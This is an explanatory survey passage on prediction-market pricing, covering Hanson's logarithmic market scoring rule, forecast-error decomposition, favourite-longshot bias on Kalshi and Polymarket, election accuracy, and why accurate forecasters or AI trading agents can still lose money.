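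In a series of posts that includes *Market Logic II*, Demski asks which logic a market would produce if nobody imposed one. The goods can be anything with a price between $0 and $1. Strategies can be correspondences covered by Kakutani's theorem, so a trader can buy below 3 cents, sell above 3 cents, and accept any position between those two trades at exactly 3 cents. A continuous function can only approximate this strategy.

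The theorem gives prices at which the market maker runs no risk. Suppose Alice wants to spend 70 cents on a good and Bob wants to use 30 cents to sell it short. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share and Bob sells one. Bob's 30 cents and the 70 cents he receives add up to a dollar, which covers his debt even if the good rises to its highest possible price. As in Eisenberg and Gale's pool, the price equals the buyer's share of the money.

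Demski then looks for trades that are safe at any prices. Someone with a claim that pays if tomorrow is rainy and cloudy should always be willing to swap it for one that pays if tomorrow is rainy. Such swaps replace a statement with one it implies, as "rainy and cloudy" implies "rainy". A dollar behaves like a statement that is certainly true, because no good is ever worth more than a dollar. Selling a good G short and setting aside a dollar as security leaves the seller with 1 − G, which is the formula for "not G" in Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

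To get the rest of the logic, Demski imagines a "very helpful" market maker that accepts every trade that exposes it to no risk. It also deals in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other goods. The proposal is still a sketch that lacks some definitions, and a reader has questioned how one of the trades, taking money for nothing, translates into logic. The resulting logic also seems likely to depend on which derivatives the market maker offers, in which case one would be choosing contracts instead of logical rules.

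## Prices in working prediction markets, 1988–2026

In the equilibrium models, everyone trades at once, at a single price that balances all their orders. In a real prediction market, people arrive one at a time, and each needs somebody to take the other side of her trade. How a market arranges this affects its prices.

### Order books and Hanson's market maker

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, use order books, which list the offers that nobody has accepted yet. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes how this works on Kalshi. A "maker" posts an offer to buy a contract at some price, and a "taker" accepts it. On 7 May 2025, a contract that paid a dollar if US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April cost 32 cents, and the opposite contract cost 72 cents. One of the two was certain to pay a dollar, but together they cost $1.04. Anyone who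 put the probability of such a rise between 28% and 32% had no reason to accept either offer, so the market had a range of prices, whereas the models have a single price.

An order book works badly when few people trade, because a new arrival may find no offers. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker for such cases, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let sₖ be the number of contracts on outcome k that the market maker has sold, each paying a dollar if k occurs. Its cost function is

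C(s) = b log(e^(s₁/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b)),

and a trader who changes the totals from s to s′ pays C(s′) − C(s). The price of a very small purchase of contract k is therefore

qₖ = e^(sₖ/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b)).

These prices always sum to 1. The larger the liquidity parameter b, the more shares traders have to buy or sell to move the price.

Suppose b is 100, there are two outcomes, and nobody has traded yet, so both contracts cost 50 cents. A risk-neutral trader who gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 buys its contract until the price reaches 60 cents, which takes 100 log 1.5, or about 40.5 contracts. She pays 100 log 1.25, or about $22.31, an average of 55 cents each. She expects the contracts to pay $24.33, so her expected profit is about $2.

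The market maker can lose at most b log n, or about $69 in the example. C(s) is never less than sₖ, so if outcome k occurs, the market maker has taken in at least sₖ − b log n and pays out sₖ. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared Hanson's rule with an order book, using 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Hanson's rule gave more accurate prices, mainly on questions that attracted little trading.

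### Three sources of error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, measure how far an automated market maker moves prices away from competitive equilibrium. They define market-clearing prices as those at which traders, dealing only with one another, can reach holdings that none of them wants to change. All purchases and sales of contracts then sum to zero, and so do all payments. A second kind of equilibrium allows the market maker to end up holding a position, and requires only that nobody wants to trade with it any further. The forecast error is then the sum of three differences:

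- sampling error, between the true probability and the market-clearing price, because traders have imperfect information;
- market-maker bias, between the market-clearing price and the price at which trade with the market maker stops;
- convergence error, between that last price and the current one.

Traders A and B from earlier sections, who give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, illustrate this. If both have the utility function −e^(−w/100), their market-clearing price is 0.786, the logarithmic pool of their beliefs. Under Hanson's rule, the market maker has sold b times the log odds of the price, which is what a trader with a belief of ½ and a risk tolerance of b would sell at that price. The market maker therefore pulls the price towards ½. The table shows what happens if A and B take turns, starting with A, and each makes the trade that looks best at the time.

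| b | Price when trade stops | Price after 4 trades | Price after 20 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.869 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.897 | 0.884 |

The price settles quickly when b is large, but at the wrong level. With a small b, it slowly approaches a level close to the market-clearing price, and until then it mostly reflects the opinion of whoever traded last. If the true probability is 0.7 and b is 10, the error after 20 trades is −0.099, made up of −0.086 from sampling, +0.011 from bias and −0.024 from convergence.

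Dudík and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for traders with constant risk aversion. For small b, the bias is proportional to b, and each trade shrinks the convergence error by a fraction that is also roughly proportional to b. As the number of traders grows, the sampling error vanishes, but the trade-off between bias and convergence error remains. They also compare Hanson's rule with separate market makers for each outcome, whose prices need not sum to 1. For the same bias and convergence error, the separate markets need between half and twice as many trades as Hanson's rule.

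### Where the price settles

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, studied which average of beliefs the price approaches when risk-averse traders with fixed opinions trade repeatedly with a market maker. If risk aversion is constant, the price approaches a geometric mean, whatever order they trade in. For some other ways of evaluating risk, it approaches a weighted power mean, a family that includes the ordinary average. If risk aversion depends on wealth, as it does for logarithmic utility, there is generally no simple formula. The price then solves a system of equations in everyone's beliefs, wealth and risk aversion, and it can depend on who traded first. The effect of trading order fades as the number of traders grows, which gives some support to using competitive equilibrium as an approximation for large markets.

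Huang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies*, work out an equilibrium for small markets. Their market maker holds a stock of two assets and accepts any trade that leaves some function of the stock unchanged, such as the product of the two quantities. If it holds 100 units of each and keeps the product constant, someone who wants 20 units of the first must pay 25 of the second, since 80 × 125 = 100 × 100. The purchase raises the price of the first asset from 1 unit of the second to 125/80, or about 1.56. Each unit a trader buys therefore makes the next more expensive, whereas a consumer in Arrow and Debreu's 1954 theory can trade any amount at the going price.

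Huang and colleagues study two traders who pay no fees and have no outside market. Trade stops when the market maker's price equals the rate at which each trader would swap a little of one asset for the other. If neither trader ends up worse off than she began, the result is Pareto optimal among the outcomes that the market maker's rule allows. Traders who take turns making their best trades converge to such a point, but which point they reach depends on the order in which they trade. When both want to buy the same asset, going first is an advantage under a further condition, because the first buyer gets the lower price. When one wants to buy and the other to sell, the first to trade is at a disadvantage in the first round.

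The outcome can also differ from the competitive one even if the final prices are the same, because the two traders' combined holdings may change. In one numerical example, both traders end up better off than in competitive equilibrium because the market maker supplies the asset they want and takes the other.

### Elections

The longest modern record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened for the 1988 US presidential election and still limit each trader to $500. Maresca summarises a study by Joyce Berg and colleagues that compared the market with 964 polls from the five elections up to 2004. The market was closer than the poll to the result 74% of the time, and its average error on the eve of an election was 1.33 percentage points. It did particularly well more than 100 days before the election. But polls taken that early measure how people would vote if the election were held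 that day and aren't forecasts, so the comparison somewhat favours the market.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared markets with statistical forecasting models in the 2024 election. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Kalshi also scored better than the models in all seven battleground states and in 19 Senate races taken together.

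This evidence is weaker than the number of daily forecasts suggests. The markets had put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the models' estimates, and he won. A steady forecast of 58% would have scored 0.176 in the national race, whatever the reasoning behind it. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so they are hardly seven independent tests. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) ranks the platforms differently, by the share of their 2024 markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. Polymarket did worst, with 67%, and PredictIt did best despite far less trading. This measure ignores how confident each price was, but it is evidence against the idea that more money always makes prices more accurate.

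### Cheap contracts

Calibration is easier to test on thousands of contracts. If prices are probabilities, contracts that cost 60 cents should pay out about 60% of the time. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the ten days before each market closed. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the close approached, but they showed the favourite–longshot bias familiar from racetracks. On average, people who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Small errors in probability can cause large percentage losses on cheap contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% on average.

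The bias was somewhat larger in the fifth of markets with the least trading but hardly varied among the rest, so it persisted even where the most money was at stake. On average, makers lost 9.6% and takers 31.5%, counting each contract equally. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the bias with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the model, takers lose more because they have more extreme beliefs and accept a worse price to be sure of getting their bet.

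Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that traders make a related mistake by betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". The money these traders lose compensates market makers for their own losses to better-informed traders.

On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the favorite–longshot bias depend on how one averages. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the contract until it settled.

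| Weighting | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each event equally | +4.1% | positive |

An event such as an election may have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. Longshots in events with many contracts did worse than other longshots, and each of these events counts only once in the last row. The margin of error for the first figure in the table also includes zero. Politics and cryptocurrency markets showed the usual bias whether weighted by dollars or by contracts, but in sports, longshots made money on both measures. No single correction therefore turns a Polymarket price into a probability. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that weather markets stand out for their errors, which an average over the whole platform can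 hide.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether the losses fell on a fixed group of gamblers. The 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, but their returns were about the same as other buyers'. Experienced buyers also lost money, as did buyers in markets without fees.

### Comparisons with simple forecasts

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) tests Kalshi's inflation markets against a trivial rule rather than a rival model. These markets offer contracts at several thresholds. If "above 0.2%" costs 70 cents and "above 0.3%" costs 32 cents, then buying the first and selling the second is a bet on a figure between the two thresholds, with an implied probability of 38%. Repeating this at each threshold gives a probability distribution and its average.

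Over 46 monthly releases of headline inflation, the typical error of this average was 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for repeating the previous month's figure and 0.27 for a six-month moving average. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the market was only about as accurate as such moving averages. The rest of the markets' distribution may add useful information, since their probabilities of high inflation helped predict it even when their average stayed close to economists' forecasts.

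The clearest market failure in Crane and Strumpf's data is in the races for the House of Representatives. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the 2024 election. Its prices scored 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time, while the FiveThirtyEight website's model scored 0.192. Betting on the model's forecasts against the market would have made money, but the contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total.

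Market prices can be wrong when hardly anyone has a reason to correct them. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, prices overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) suggests that such a distortion persists when few informed traders trade against it, and cites an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks.

These figures cover only events that somebody chose to list. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, found 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament, with about $54 million of trading. Sudan's civil war had four contracts and $41,000, and Nigeria's 2023 presidential election had three and $4,600. Football results are easy to verify, while traders may dispute whether a ceasefire has held. Good calibration on listed events is therefore weak evidence about how well a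 market would forecast a war.

### Prices of distant events

A contract ties up money until the event is decided. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and gives an event two years away a probability of 5%. Her money would grow by about 8.2% over the two years, so she buys the contract only if it costs less than 4.6 cents. Betting against the event ties up nearly a whole dollar, so she does it only if the contract costs more than 12.2 cents. At any price in between, she stays out, even if she is sure that 12 cents is too much. Longshots can therefore stay overpriced more easily than underpriced. Likely events can more easily stay underpriced, so prices tend to be too close to 50 cents.

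Maresca credits the economist Werner Antweiler with the general analysis, published in 2012. Maresca also cites a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former exchange. Page and Clemen found that prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before an event but clearly biased further ahead, by 4.7 to 10.9 points. A long wait before the event can't be the main cause of the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi, since their prices come from the last ten days.

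Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Too few long-dated markets have ended since then to show whether this helps, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. In the simulation, the true probability is known and the traders have the same information at both horizons.

| Time until the event | Interest | Share of wealth in the market |
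|---|---|---|
| 4 days | no | 75% |
| 2 years | no | 17% |
| 2 years | yes | 62% |

The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 points, whereas Antweiler's theory predicts about 6. Interest removed 83% of the loss of accuracy. But language models may trade more rationally than people, so the size of the bias is less convincing than the direction of the effects.

### An informed minority

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of Polymarket's profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. About 40% of users made some profit, according to Akey's co-authors, interviewed in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026). Even among users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, the typical one lost around $140, according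 to Pew Research Center.

If a few traders make most of the money, they may also be the ones who make prices accurate. The Jerusalem Post reports that Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo and colleagues tested this on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They classified about 3% as skilled. Gomez explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these traders react to news first and that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. The majority do most of the trading but don't improve accuracy, and the skilled minority profits from their losses.

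Some of the supposedly skilled traders may just have been lucky. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of them still counted as skilled in later data. Luck alone would produce only about 3%, so much of the skill is probably real. Akey and colleagues find only modest persistence in monthly profits, which they think may not reflect skill at all. Wealth is a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the top earners were skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. The selection of accurate traders described in an earlier section has evidently progressed little in three years.

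Crane and Strumpf find a similar division of labour on Kalshi in 2024. Its traders were 86% male, half were under 30, and their money came from areas where only 28% had voted Republican. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. Party loyalty showed more clearly on PredictIt in 2016, where an $850 cap limited how much such traders could bet. Registered Republicans put 58% of their contracts on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36%. This supports the view that a market can price an election without a representative crowd if people who trade for profit can bet enough to set the price.

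### Forecasting well and losing money

Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders earned no more than others, because they tended to buy after the price had moved (Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises the study). For example, someone who pays 97 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a near-certain event happens will usually be right, but can gain only 3 cents.

Even a forecaster who disagrees with the market and is closer to the truth can lose. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes:

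| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The forecast has a smaller squared error than the prices, 0.918 against 0.980. But a Kelly bettor who stakes her money in proportion to it loses 28 cents per dollar on average, mostly on outcome 1. This is consistent with the earlier result that a Kelly bettor's wealth reflects her accuracy, because that result measures accuracy by log loss. The forecast has a worse log loss than the prices because it gives the most likely outcome a probability of only 4%.

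Gu and colleagues show that each such measure has its own matching way to bet. For squared error, the forecaster should buy 2(p − q) contracts on each outcome, where p is her forecast and q the price, and sell where this is negative. In the example she then expects to gain 14 cents. Her advantage in squared error accounts for 6.2 cents of this, and the squared distance between her forecast and the prices accounts for the other 7.8. The squared distance is never negative, so a forecaster may profit even if she is less accurate than the market. If the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 0.5, someone who forecasts 0.9 is further from the truth than the market but still buys the right contract. In a real market, her own trades move the price, which reduces her gain.

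AI traders show the same gap between accuracy and profit. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, although several forecast better than the market. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a 57-day trial by other researchers in which six language models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Gu and colleagues report encouraging returns from live trading with their own method on Kalshi, but only for a month. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market takes about 350 resolved questions.
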